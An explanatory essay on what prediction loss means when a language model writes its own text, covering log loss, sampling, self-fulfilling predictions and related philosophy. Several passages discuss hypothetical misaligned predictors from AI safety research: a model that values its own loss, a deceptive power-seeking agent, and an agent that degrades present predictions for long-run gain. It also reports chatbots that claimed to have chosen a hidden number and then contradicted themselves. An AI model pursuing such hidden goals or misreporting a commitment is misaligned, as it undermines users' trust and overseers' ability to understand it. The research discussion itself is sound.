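# What prediction loss refers to when a language model generates its own text

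## Prediction loss, and what changes when a model writes

A language model is a program that takes text and gives a probability to each word that might come next. The large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers first set the weights by having the network predict enormous amounts of text that people have already written. The same network can then produce new text. A program picks a next word according to the network's probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the network again on the longer text.

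Prediction loss measures how badly a prediction did. During training its meaning is clear, because the text already exists and the prediction can be compared with the actual next word. When the model writes, there is no next word yet. AI safety researchers have considered models that value accurate prediction for its own sake. If a model did, it is hard to say what it would be trying to predict correctly while writing. It might be its own output, the training data, what a human writer would have written, text that will exist later, or some fact about the world. Researchers disagree about whether any real model has a goal of this sort.

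### Log loss takes a prediction and a label

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The prefix is all the text before the token that the model is predicting. In a simplified example from the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the prefix is "So long and thanks for", and the model assigns probabilities of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". A real model spreads its probability over a far larger vocabulary, but its output is also a list of tokens with probabilities that sum to one.

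Nobody can score that list without a second ingredient, the token to score it against. This token is the label. The usual score for language models is log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the label:

loss(p, y) = −ln p(y)

Here p is the prediction and y is the label. With the natural logarithm, the loss is measured in nats. Suppose a model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to three tokens, A, B and C. If the label is A, the loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.69 nats. If the label is B, the loss is 1.20 nats, and if it is C, 1.61 nats. The prediction is the same in all three cases, so its loss is undefined until a label is given.

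The loss is zero when the model gives the label a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability falls towards zero. The probabilities of the other tokens affect the loss only by reducing the probability left for the label.

Log loss is also sensible to train on because a predictor minimizes its average loss only by giving each continuation the probability with which it actually occurs. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. Suppose a prefix appears many times in a body of text, followed by A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%. A predictor that reports exactly those proportions has an average loss of 1.03 nats, while one that exaggerates, with 0.8 on A and 0.1 on each of the others, averages 1.26.

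The property depends on where the labels come from, though. Suppose they came from another body of text, in which C followed 50% of the time and A only 20%. The report of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 would then have an average loss of 1.30 nats, and the best report would be 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. So "report the true probabilities" is good advice only once it is clear which tokens the probabilities are about. A prediction's referent is whatever supplies the label, and so determines what "correct" means for that prediction.

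### Training on existing text, and sampling without it

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, prediction loss is measured against existing text. Jurafsky and Martin describe the procedure one position at a time. The model receives the real tokens so far and outputs its probabilities for the next token, and the training program computes the loss against the token that actually comes next. The program then adds that real token to the prefix, whatever the model predicted, and moves to the next position. This is called teacher forcing. If the text reads "The capital of Australia is Canberra", then "Canberra" is the label after "is". A model that favoured "Sydney" incurs a large loss there, but its prefix at the next position still contains "Canberra". The program averages the losses over the sequence and adjusts the weights to reduce the average. Nobody has to label the text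 by hand, because the label at each position is the next token in the text.

Some of these labels are extremely hard to predict, but they are still definite. The essay *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* describes the task of predicting all the text on the internet, which probably includes lists of products of two primes, each followed by its factors. Anyone trying to predict the factors may be unable to work them out, but the factors are in the text, and the loss is measured against them.

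In the simplest form of text generation, called sampling, a program draws the next token at random from the model's probabilities, so a token with probability 0.3 is drawn about three times in ten. It then adds the token to the prefix and runs the model again. After a few hundred steps, most of the prefix may be self-written text, meaning tokens sampled from the model. Developers often sharpen the probabilities before sampling by lowering a setting called the temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become roughly 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. This makes unlikely tokens appear less often, but there is still no label to compare the model's probabilities with.

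Sampling differs from training in two ways: the prefix includes the model's own output, and there is no label. Engineers worried about the prefix first. In *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015) pointed out that a model trained only on real prefixes may make serious mistakes when it receives its own. An early mistake becomes part of the input, which puts the model in a situation that training never covered and leads to further mistakes.

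Their remedy was to include the model's own tokens in its input during training. At each position, the program randomly adds either the real token or one generated by the model to the prefix, and the probability of using the model's token rises as training goes on. The label is still the next token of the original text. In a photo-captioning test, this raised a standard measure of overlap with human captions from 28.8 to 30.6. A model that received only its own tokens from the start of training scored 11.2.

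A small example shows the problem with keeping the old label. Suppose the training corpus consists of two equally common texts, "Australia Canberra" and "Japan Tokyo". While working through the Japanese text, the program uses the model's own first word, which happens to be "Australia". The label for the second word is still "Tokyo", because it comes from the original text. If the program always uses the model's own first word, then over many rounds "Tokyo" and "Canberra" are each the label after "Australia" half the time. A model then gets the lowest loss by ignoring the country and giving each city a probability of 0.5.

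Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, proved the general result for sequences of two symbols. Once the model's own tokens have fully replaced the real ones, the best-scoring model treats the second symbol as independent of the first. With a mixture of real and self-written tokens, the optimum moves closer to the truth but does not reach it. The objective is therefore not proper, even though each term in it is an ordinary log loss. The captions did improve, and Huszár guessed that training had stopped before the model got near the bad optimum.

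The difficulty persists in larger models. *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction* (2024) rejects the coin-flipping method for language because splicing a model's tokens into real text often gives something ungrammatical or false. *Bridging the Training-Inference Gap in LLMs by Leveraging Self-Generated Tokens* (2024) raises a related problem, that the spliced sequence can drift from the original in meaning as well as wording. Its fix includes a new sequence of labels generated by the model. For each of these methods, engineers had to choose what to score the model against after it departed from the original text, and they made that choice on practical grounds when they could have chosen differently.

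In ordinary use, nothing computes a loss, so nobody decides what counts as the label. A user types a request, the program samples a reply, and the weights don't change. Software can report the log probability of each sampled token, but this gives a loss only if the sampled token counts as the label.

Companies also train the models they release after pretraining, and Jurafsky and Martin describe two later stages. In instruction tuning, the model trains on examples of requests with suitable responses, still with log loss and with labels from existing text. In the next stage, people choose the better of two continuations, and developers use reinforcement learning or a similar method to make the preferred kind more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model typically writes a complete response and receives a reward for the whole of it. Its training therefore includes a great deal of its own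 text, but the reward does not define a correct next token.

### The loss-valuing predictor

The training procedure lowers the loss, but that doesn't settle whether the resulting network has a goal, or whether any goal it has is low loss.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, distinguish the purpose for which a system was shaped from the goal, if any, that the system pursues. A bottle cap, in their example, keeps water in the bottle because a designer looked for a shape that would, but the cap has no goal. They count a system as an optimizer only if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it represents. They call the objective used in training the base objective. If the trained system is itself an optimizer, its own objective is the mesa-objective, which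 can differ from the base objective. Evolution, for example, selected humans for passing on their genes, yet some humans decide to have no children. Hubinger and colleagues offer this only as a loose analogy, but it is enough to show that a system's goal does not follow from what the system was selected for.

A language model could thus reach a very low loss without pursuing any goal. Given a prefix, it would assign good probabilities to the next token because training had changed the weights that gave worse ones. The loss-valuing predictor, by contrast, is a hypothetical model that wants low prediction loss for its own sake and chooses its outputs to achieve it.

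*Reward is not the optimization target*, an essay on the parallel question about reward, reserves the term "reward optimizer" for an agent that gets a lot of reward and would also reliably choose the reward without the task over the task without the reward. In the essay's example, the agent would rather get reward without eating the pizza than eat the pizza without getting reward. By the same test, a loss-valuing predictor would give up fluent, true or helpful text whenever it could get a lower loss without it. A model can tend to predict well without meeting this test.

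*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) lists several things a large language model might be internally, including "an agent minimizing its cross-entropy loss" (cross-entropy loss is the average log loss), a loose collection of heuristics, a simulator of various humans, and a deceptive, power-seeking agent. The paper's working assumption is that the model predicts the world without any such scheme. It separately lists an agent that maximizes its accuracy over the long run, which might make a poor prediction now to make later ones easier. The term "loss-valuing predictor" covers both an agent that cares only about the loss on the present token and one that cares about the total, so writers need to specify which they mean when the difference affects an argument.

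*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design at the other extreme. (This is Yoshua Bengio; Samy Bengio led the work on scheduled sampling.) The predictor may forecast the effects of its own answers, but it should have no stake in which outcomes follow. The proposed training process therefore never feeds the effects of releasing an answer back into the model. A loss-valuing predictor does have a stake, at least in its own score. The proposal is evidence that the group takes this worry seriously, but not that present models have such a stake.

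Even as a hypothesis, "it wants low loss" is incomplete. Log loss is calculated from a prediction and a label, and the hypothesis doesn't specify which labels the predictor wants to predict well.

### The Sydney sentence

A user asks a model for a short essay about Australia. The model writes an opening paragraph and then samples the sentence "The capital of Australia is Sydney," although the capital is Canberra.

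The model can make this slip even when it gives the correct answer a high probability. Suppose that after "The capital of Australia is" it gave 0.90 to "Canberra", 0.08 to "Sydney" and 0.02 to "Melbourne" (these figures are invented and assume each name is one token). Sampling from these probabilities will produce "Sydney" 8% of the time. When it does, the essay contains a falsehood that the model had given a low probability, and that falsehood becomes part of the prefix for everything after it.

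If the same words had appeared in a training document, such as a school pupil's essay, "Sydney" would be the label, and the loss on it would be 2.53 nats. The next label would be whatever the pupil wrote next, whether the pupil noticed the mistake or built a paragraph on it. To predict well, the model would have to predict what a pupil who had made this mistake would write, and the real capital would matter only so far as it affected that.

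No pupil wrote the generated essay. The model could go on with "As the seat of government, Sydney is home to the federal parliament", which fits what it has just written but compounds the error. It could also go on with "Actually, the capital is Canberra", which is true but would look strange in a finished essay. Geography determines which sentence is true, but whether a prediction is correct depends on the label, the token that actually comes next in a document. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.7 to "As" and 0.1 to "Actually". Its loss is 0.36 nats if the label is "As" and 2.30 nats if the label is "Actually", but there is no document to supply the label.

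## The argument that nothing fixed makes a self-written token correct

The essay about Australia has no document behind it, but a program is about to sample its next token, and perhaps that token is the label. If so, the model's prediction influences the label it is scored against. A model that gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.9 will usually write "Sydney", and a model that gives it 0.08 usually won't, so both have predicted their own output correctly.

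The argument has four steps:

1. A prediction is accurate only if it matches some outcome.
2. When a model writes its own text, the only outcome is the token that the program samples.
3. The program draws that token from the model's prediction, so the chance of each token equals the probability that the model gave it.
4. Every prediction therefore matches the chances of its own outcomes, and no particular prediction is the correct one.

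A weather forecast, by contrast, can be wrong because the rain does not depend on it. If a forecaster announces a 90% chance of rain on each of a hundred days and it rains on thirty of them, the forecasts were bad. But if a sprinkler were set to switch on each morning with whatever probability the forecaster had announced, a forecast of sprinkling would be right at 90%, 30% or any other figure.

The probability that the program writes a whole passage, such as an essay, also equals the probability that the model gives it, because both are the product of the token probabilities. A model that reliably repeats the word "the" predicts its own output as well as one that writes good essays.

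Hubinger and colleagues reach the same conclusion in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. They write that if a model comes to believe it is predicting its own output, then "essentially any output is a valid prediction", and that it would be very hard to guarantee anything about what the model will do.

Their claim holds only if the model treats its own output as what it is predicting. It might do so because it has information that it wrote the prefix, or because it infers this from the text. Ordinary sampling makes the inference possible by feeding the model's tokens back to it. They argue that the model's ability to make this inference depends on whether it is better at recognizing its own text than at producing text that passes for real. They suspect that recognition is generally easier, since some things, such as the factors of a very large number, are much easier to check than to produce,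 but they accept that the opposite may hold for some problems. When they had GPT-3.5 name the author of an article it had just generated, it answered "an AI writer".

They discuss two remedies. The first, which they doubt would work, is for developers to try to keep the model from finding out that it wrote the prefix. The second is to aim for a model that treats any prefix, whoever wrote it, as if it had appeared on the internet, and predicts what would follow there. They consider the problem minor because a model for which any continuation is valid would be useless, so companies would have to fix it for commercial reasons.

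Their preferred remedy does not change the sampling. The program still draws each token from the model's probabilities, but those probabilities are now about internet text and can be wrong. So sampling alone does not make every prediction valid; the model must also treat the sampled token as what it is predicting.

### Undefined, underdetermined or self-fulfilling

The claim that there is no correct next token could mean several things. In the Sydney example, the model gave "Canberra" a probability of 0.90 and "Sydney" 0.08, and the program sampled "Sydney".

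- The loss might be undefined. There is no label, so there is no number to calculate.
- The loss might be underdetermined. Scored against the sampled token, the prediction has a loss of 2.53 nats. Scored against an encyclopedia, in which "Canberra" comes next, it has a loss of 0.11. Each figure is definite, but nothing in the sampling procedure picks one of them as the real loss.
- The prediction might be self-fulfilling. The sampled token is the label and the loss is 2.53 nats, but over many repetitions "Sydney" comes up 8% of the time, just as the model predicted. Had the model given it 50%, it would have come up 50% of the time.

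These claims exclude one another. A prediction can be self-fulfilling only if there is a label for it to bring about, so the loss must be defined and someone must have settled which label counts. The four-step argument supports only the claim that the prediction is self-fulfilling. Its second premise provides exactly one label, so the loss is neither undefined nor underdetermined. Without that premise, the argument shows only that every prediction matches its outcomes *if* the sampled token is the label.

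If the loss is undefined while the model writes, a loss-valuing predictor gets no guidance from its goal. If the loss is underdetermined, the goal gives some guidance, but two such predictors could favour quite different text, depending on which labels define the loss each one values. If predictions are self-fulfilling, the predictor can't misjudge the probabilities, although log loss still favours predictions that make one token nearly certain.

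### Testing the premises

A prediction can hardly be accurate without an outcome to match. Instead of using a single token, one could compare the model's probabilities with a table of frequencies, such as how often each city follows those words in a certain library. But someone has to choose the library, and a different library could make a different prediction correct.

The premise that the sampled token is the only outcome is much weaker. Once the program has sampled a token, anyone can score the prediction against it, so the loss is defined. But they can score it just as easily against any other token. If an editor later changes "Sydney" to "Canberra", the model's loss against the corrected essay is 0.11 nats.

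Much of the text in a conversation is not self-written. Suppose the essay ends with the model asking whether the user wants a section on climate. The network can assign probabilities to the user's reply, but they can be badly wrong. It might give "yes" a probability of 0.9 when only 40% of users agree. The model's question influences what the user types, but it doesn't make the chance of "yes" equal to the model's probability. The model's probabilities for the results of a web search or calculation it requests can be wrong in the same way, so the argument doesn't apply to any of these tokens. Nearly all the tokens after a request for an essay are self-written, but self-written tokens may be a small minority in a session where the model mostly reads files and search results.

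The premise about how the program draws the token is exactly true only at a temperature of 1. Take a choice between two tokens, with a probability of p for one of them. At a temperature of 0.5, the program picks that token with a chance of

p² / (p² + (1 − p)²)

If the model gives a token a probability of 0.7, the program chooses it 84% of the time, so the predicted probability is too low. With two possible tokens, only probabilities of 0, 0.5 and 1 match how often the program chooses the token. With more tokens, a prediction matches only if it divides the probability equally among the tokens with nonzero probability. At a temperature of zero, the program always takes the most probable token, so apart from ties, the prediction matches only if the model gives one token a probability of 1.

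So under settings that developers often use, not every prediction matches its outcomes. The wider conclusion still holds, because certainty about "Canberra" would be right, and so would certainty about "Sydney" or "the". Lowering the temperature reduces the number of self-fulfilling predictions, but it does not make any one token the correct one.

### An object that nobody chose

A label might also come from outside the visible conversation. The game of twenty questions is a useful test of this. One player thinks of an object, the other tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions, and the object determines which answers are right. If the object is a violin, "yes" is the wrong answer to "Is it alive?", however likely the player was to give it.

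Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, argue that a chatbot told to think of an object for a game of twenty questions does not choose one. It generates each answer to fit the earlier ones, and many objects remain possible until late in the game. They point out that if the user gives up, asks for the object, and then has the program generate that reply again, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits all the answers equally well. A player who had chosen an object at the start would have named the same one both times. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026), which presents a version of the game for teaching students about language models, compares this to the physicist John Archibald Wheeler's "surprise" version, in which the object emerges from the questions instead of existing from the start.

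Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*. Each conversation began with a request that the model think of a whole number from 1 to 10 without revealing it, and a reply that it had done so. The researchers then asked whether the number was 1, or, in separate conversations, 2, 3 and so on up to 10, with 200 trials for each number. If the model fixes on a number before the question and answers honestly, the ten probabilities of "yes" must add up to 1, because whichever number it chose, "yes" is the right answer to exactly one of the ten questions.

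For most of the 17 models, the totals did not come close to 1. Seven models, including several versions of GPT-4o, never answered "yes" to any number. Three had totals fairly close to 1, but one of these, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, had a total of 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3 and 0.08 when it was 1 to 20. Its "yes" answers also clustered on 7, a number people often choose.

A total far from 1 is good evidence that the model had not fixed a number, but a total of 1 is not good evidence that it had, since a model that answered "yes" to each question at random 10% of the time would also pass. The test can also be used to check how well a model predicts what human players say, though Huang and colleagues do not use it this way. Human players have a number in mind, so if their opponents guess blindly, the chances of "yes" across the ten numbers add up to 1. The models that always answered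 "no" were therefore poor predictors of human players. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and most had further training as chatbots, so this isn't evidence about pure text predictors.

The same researchers had GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini choose an object and answer up to 250 questions comparing it with others in size, weight and similar properties. GPT-4o mini contradicted itself in all 200 games, after 41 questions on average, and GPT-4o did so in 86.5% of its games. Huang and colleagues blamed the failures mainly on the lack of a fixed object. But GPT-4o still contradicted itself in 72.5% of games when they told it the object at every step and gave it the correct rankings, so much of the trouble must have been with making the comparisons.

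Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) give a mathematical argument in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* about agents whose replies depend only on the visible conversation. Suppose that in a game of Hangman, in which one player guesses a hidden word letter by letter, the conversation so far fits both "cat" and "car". The user guesses T, which the host must accept if the word is "cat" and reject if it is "car". The conversation is the same in both cases, so the agent has the same chance of accepting T and can't be right in both. They conclude that no such agent can answer consistently from a fixed secret while the conversation leaves more than one secret possible.

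The conclusion also assumes that the secret can differ between games with the same visible text. A program that always plays with the word "cat" depends only on the visible conversation, yet it never contradicts its secret or reveals it early. A language model's weights could fix a secret in the same way. At temperature 0.1, the August 2024 GPT-4o answered "yes" to 7 about 90% of the time, to 6 about 9% of the time, and almost never to anything else, which is close to how a player who always thinks of 7 would answer. The proof rules out a secret that is chosen afresh, varies from game to game, and leaves no trace in the text.

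Baldelli and colleagues tested for such choices by copying a conversation partway through and continuing each copy separately. In one copy they asked the model for its secret. In each of the others they asked whether the secret was a particular word that fitted the game so far. Ordinary chatbots failed to confirm the revealed word and reject the rest, whatever their size. Agents with a private memory, which the user couldn't see but the model received at every turn, did much better.

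Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026), in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, report five full games of Bulls and Cows played in Turkish with ChatGPT Voice in November 2026. The host thinks of a five-digit number with no repeated digit, then says how many digits of each guess are in the right place and how many are in the number but misplaced. There are 27,216 possible numbers, so a program can list every one that still fits the host's answers. ChatGPT said it had picked a number in each game, but between the fourth and seventh turns its answers stopped fitting any possible number. In one game, its first six answers left only 73685. When the player guessed 73685, it replied that just two digits were in the right place. Five games on one account is a small sample, but the contradictions were clear.

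Their analysis of a better host bears more directly on whether anything makes an answer correct. Imagine a host that keeps no number. For each guess, it picks a number at random from those still possible and gives the answer that number would require. It never contradicts itself. Its games have exactly the same statistical pattern as those of a host that picked a number at random before the start, and in simulation the player needed 5.92 guesses on average against either. No one could tell from the questions and answers which host the player had faced. But when the host kept no number, its opening answer was correct only because the host gave it.

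The answers then restrict one another. Against an honest host, the number of possibilities in a typical game fell from 27,216 to 3,864 after one guess, then to 542, about 54, 5 and finally 1. A host with no secret number has many consistent answers to choose from at the start and very few by the fifth turn. So a model's earlier text can set a standard for its later text, but that standard is only consistency, and the model need not be trying to meet it. ChatGPT Voice's impossible score for 73685 was wrong by the rules of the game. If the label was whatever the model sampled, the prediction behind that score still matched its outcome.

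A fixed answer is easy to supply from outside. Shanahan and colleagues point out that a chatbot could record its object in a hidden note, or in encoded form in the visible conversation. Kocakir and Ugurdag propose that a server draw the number, keep it where the model can't read it, and have ordinary software score the guesses. Some recent systems also keep a model's private reasoning from one turn to the next, so the model could write its number there. Without such a record, a number the model silently "picked" is not kept, because the stored calculations that a network reuses while generating text follow entirely from its weights and the tokens it has processed, and chance enters only through the tokens that the program samples.

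These games show that a self-written answer can have a fixed standard of correctness, but not that the model's prediction is about that standard. When 73685 is stored on a server, that number determines the correct score for each guess, but a loss-valuing predictor might still value only matching its own samples.

### Shopping lists, intentions and leaps

Philosophers have long distinguished between describing the world accurately and making it a certain way. Konek and Levinstein's *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory* takes an example from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). A man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The list and the record may end up with the same words on them. But suppose the man comes home with margarine. If his list has butter on it, he has made a mistake in shopping, whereas if the detective's record has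 butter on it, the mistake is in the record. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit, because the record should match the purchases, while the purchases should match the list.

During training, a model's probabilities are like the detective's record, since the training program corrects the model and never the document. During sampling, they are more like the shopping list, since the program uses them to choose what to write. The numbers can be identical in both cases. If we still treat them as a record during sampling, they will be accurate whatever they are, just as the detective's notes would be if the shopper used them as his list.

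*Prediction and Decision* (Hieronymi, 2026) draws a similar distinction for people. A player may predict that she will lose a match, or decide to throw it. She expects to lose in both cases, but only the prediction is a judgment about how the match will go if she doesn't try to lose. This suggests that calling a model's output a "prediction" may be misleading when a program is about to act on it. It doesn't establish whether the model decides anything, since people also act on shopping lists, which don't make decisions.

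In "Epistemic Freedom" (1989), David Velleman treated intentions as a kind of belief. As Holton explains the view in *Free Will XV*, to intend to do something is to believe that one will do it as a result of having that very belief. Someone could then believe either "I will take the train" or "I will drive" and be right, although the two beliefs contradict each other. Velleman used this to help explain why people seem free when they deliberate. *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom* finds serious problems in accounts of this sort and argues that people seem free partly because their evidence leaves open what they will decide.

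The disagreement is about human freedom, but it brings out a distinction that the four-step argument can obscure, between the claim that any prediction would be right and the claim that any prediction could occur. Given a prefix and its weights, a network produces one definite set of probabilities. If accuracy doesn't explain why it produces that set rather than another, something else does, and the obvious candidate is what the model learned in training.

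The closest parallel is a case called Leap, from Hilary Greaves's "Epistemic Decision Theory" (2013). Bob stands at the edge of a chasm, wondering whether he can jump across. Confidence helps him, and his chance of success equals his degree of belief that he will succeed. If he is 70% confident, he has a 70% chance. Similarly, when a model samples at a temperature of 1, each token's chance of being written equals the probability the model assigns to it.

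Greaves used cases like this to challenge the view that rational belief is a matter of pursuing accuracy. Any degree of confidence Bob has will match his chance of success, so any of them seems acceptable. But if he is certain that he will succeed, he will, and his belief will be perfectly accurate, which it can never be if he is only 70% confident.

Konek and Levinstein reply that two different things are under evaluation, the state of having a belief and the act of adopting it. They measure inaccuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared distance between a person's confidence and the truth, with truth counted as 1 and falsehood as 0. Suppose Bob is 70% confident and asks how accurate some other level of confidence, y, would be. If he treats his chance of success as fixed at 0.7, the expected score is

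0.7(1 − y)² + 0.3y²

This is lowest, at 0.21, when y is 0.7. The same is true wherever he starts, so every level of confidence looks best to the person who has it. If Bob instead takes into account that adopting y would change his chance to y, the expected score is

y(1 − y)² + (1 − y)y² = y(1 − y)

This falls to zero when y is 0 or 1, so he is most accurate when he makes himself certain of either success or failure.

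Konek and Levinstein hold that only the evaluation of states bears on whether a belief is rational, because beliefs should fit the world. Changing the world to fit one's beliefs may be useful, but it is a practical achievement, like any other action with good results. On their account, Bob is rational at any level of confidence. They keep the idea that rational belief aims at accuracy, but accept that in Leap this aim does not determine how confident Bob should be.

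Their view does single out one answer in other cases where a belief affects its own truth. In Promotion, also from Greaves, an insecure boss prefers employees who lack confidence, so Alice's chance of promotion is 1 minus her confidence that she will get it. If she is 70% confident, her chance is only 30%, and she can see that her belief is wrong. Only 50% is stable, because it produces a chance of 50%. Bob's answer is open because the chance always equals his belief, whatever that belief is. Sampling at a temperature of 1 is likewise designed so that each token's chance of being chosen equals the probability the model gives it.

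The two evaluations differ most sharply in Greaves's case of the imps. Emily can see a child playing in front of her. Ten more children are indoors, and each will come out with a chance of 1 minus half of Emily's confidence that the first child is there. If she is certain that the first child is there, each of the ten has a 50% chance of coming out, and her expected total of squared errors is 2.5. If she could convince herself that the first child is not there, all ten would certainly come out. She would be completely wrong about one child and right about the other ten, for a total of 1. Konek and Levinstein agree that adopting the false belief would make her more accurate overall, but say that holding it would still be irrational. A language model whose goal was long-run accuracy would face a similar trade-off.

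A predictor is consequence-blind if it chooses a prediction without regard to what making that prediction will cause. Konek and Levinstein think a rational believer evaluates beliefs in this way. Such a predictor would not accept Emily's bargain. But if it counts its own sampled token as the label, it is in Bob's position and has no reason to change whatever prediction it already has. A predictor that does weigh the effects of its predictions would behave like Bob choosing how confident to be. It would choose to be certain of some token, but the score would not determine which one.

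## If the correct token is the one the model samples

The correct token may be the one the model samples. The average loss then depends only on the model's prediction, so the model can lower it by becoming more certain, whether or not the text improves.

### Expected loss and entropy

Suppose a model gives the possible next tokens probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, and the program samples at a temperature of 1. Token i comes up with probability pᵢ, and the loss is then −ln pᵢ. The average loss over the possible draws is

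H(p) = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

This is the entropy of the prediction, a standard measure of how spread out its probability is. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when every token is equally likely.

When the labels are the model's own samples, the average loss is 1.03 nats for the prediction 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and 0.39 nats for 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. If the labels instead come from a fixed source, such as a body of text in which the three tokens follow this prefix 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, the first prediction still averages 1.03 nats, but the second averages 1.55. Changing from the first prediction to the second therefore cuts the loss on the model's own samples by more than half, but raises the loss on the fixed source by about half.

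The loss against a fixed source has two parts. One is the entropy of the source, 1.03 nats here, which the prediction cannot change. The other is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a penalty for differing from the source, which is zero for the first prediction and 0.52 nats for the second. When a model supplies its own labels, this penalty is always zero, so the loss is the entropy of the model's own prediction, which the model can change.

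In the essay about Australia, the prediction that favoured "Canberra" has an entropy of 0.38 nats. A model certain to write "Sydney" would have a self-scored loss of zero.

Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, hold that a forecaster should aim for the sharpest forecasts that are still calibrated. Calibration is agreement between the forecasts and what happens, and sharpness is how concentrated the forecasts are. A model that predicts its own samples at a temperature of 1 is automatically calibrated, so it can improve only in sharpness.

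Other scoring rules give the same result. Gneiting and Raftery treat scores as rewards, so higher is better, and prove a theorem that covers every proper score. The expected score of any fixed report is an average weighted by the true probabilities, so it changes linearly with them. Under a proper score, a forecaster who reports the true probabilities always gets the best expected score available. The honest forecaster's expected score is therefore the maximum of these linear functions, which makes it convex, and a convex function reaches its maximum on the boundary of the set of possible probabilities. If the score is strictly proper, the maximum can occur only at the corners of that set, where one token has a probability of 1.

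The Brier score for several outcomes adds up the squared errors over every possible token. If a model predicts three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, its expected score against its own samples is 0.62. With probabilities 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, it is 0.185.

The theorem does not determine which corner is best. Under log loss they all tie, because a predictor that is certain of a token and then samples it has zero loss, whichever token it is. Adding an amount that depends only on which token appears can break the tie, and the score remains strictly proper. Suppose the scorer adds a penalty of 0.1 nats whenever the token is "Sydney". Someone forecasting a fixed text would ignore the penalty, because their forecast could not change how often "Sydney" appears. A predictor that took account of its effect on its own samples would avoid writing "Sydney".

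### Being right and scoring well

A fixed point is a prediction that is right about the outcome, given that the model made it. At a temperature of 1, every prediction is a fixed point, just as every level of confidence was right for Bob in the Leap case. Far fewer predictions have the lowest possible loss. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, exactly 100,000 predictions do, each certain of a different token.

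A prediction of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 can match the chances exactly and still have an expected loss of 1.03 nats. In weather forecasting, better instruments would usually reduce some of the loss by providing missing information. When a model generates its own text, its probabilities set the chances, so there is nothing more to find out about them before sampling. The expected loss can only fall if the model writes less varied text.

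As in Bob's case, only a predictor that counts its own effect on the chances has a reason to do that.

### Two gradients

A training program can also count that effect or ignore it. A gradient shows how the loss would change if each of a model's numbers rose slightly, and training moves each number in the direction that lowers the loss. For simplicity, this example uses only the logits, the raw scores that a network gives to tokens before software converts those scores into probabilities. Raising one token's logit raises that token's probability and lowers the others.

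In one procedure, the program samples a token and then trains on it exactly as if it had come from a document. The gradient of log loss for each logit is the token's probability, minus 1 if that token is the label. For the prediction 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, this gives:

| Sampled token | How often | Gradient for A | Gradient for B | Gradient for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | −0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| B | 30% | 0.5 | −0.7 | 0.2 |
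| C | 20% | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.8 |
| Average | | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Sampling A pushes its probability up, sampling B or C pushes it down, and on average the pushes cancel. The same is true of any prediction and of a network's weights as well as its logits, because

Σ pᵢ ∇(−ln pᵢ) = −Σ ∇pᵢ = 0

where ∇ stands for the gradient. The last step holds because the probabilities always add up to 1, so their changes must add up to zero.

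The other procedure takes the gradient of the whole expected loss, including how changing the prediction changes what the program samples. This adds the term −Σ (∇pᵢ) ln pᵢ, which gives the gradient of the entropy. For the logit of token i, the gradient is −pᵢ(ln pᵢ + H), or −0.17 for A, 0.05 for B and 0.12 for C in the example. Training moves against the gradient, so it makes A more likely and the other two less likely. In general, a token's logit rises if the loss on that token is below the average, which favours whatever the model already tends to write.

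The first calculation corresponds to a predictor that ignores the effects of its predictions, and the second to one that takes them into account. This correspondence is only mathematical, because a training program can follow either gradient without the network having any goal.

### Temperature and repeated retraining

The first gradient averages zero only if the program samples from the model's actual probabilities. A temperature of 0.5 turns 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 into about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11, so the model's probability for A is too low. If the model is updated to predict these new figures, the program sharpens them again, to about 0.87, 0.11 and 0.02. Each update matches the probabilities used in the previous round, but the program then sharpens the updated predictions, so the probability of A approaches 1 over repeated rounds.

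To find where such a sequence can stop, let T be the temperature. The program samples token i with probability pᵢ^(1/T) / Z, where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. At a fixed point this must equal pᵢ for every token with a nonzero probability. Dividing both sides by pᵢ and multiplying by Z gives

pᵢ^(1/T − 1) = Z

Z is the same for every token, and the exponent is nonzero unless T is 1, so at any other positive temperature all the nonzero pᵢ must be equal. The equal splits that match their outcomes at a temperature of 0.5 are therefore the only fixed points at any positive temperature other than 1. Certainty is the special case in which one token has all the probability.

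Not all of these fixed points are stable. At a temperature of 0.5, an even split between two tokens matches the distribution the model samples from. But if the model starts by giving one token a probability of 0.51 and repeatedly updates its prediction to match its sampling distribution, that probability rises to 0.52, then 0.54, and eventually approaches 1. At temperatures above 1, the same updates make the probabilities more even. At a temperature of 2, probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become 0.42, 0.32 and 0.26, then 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30, and approach an even split.

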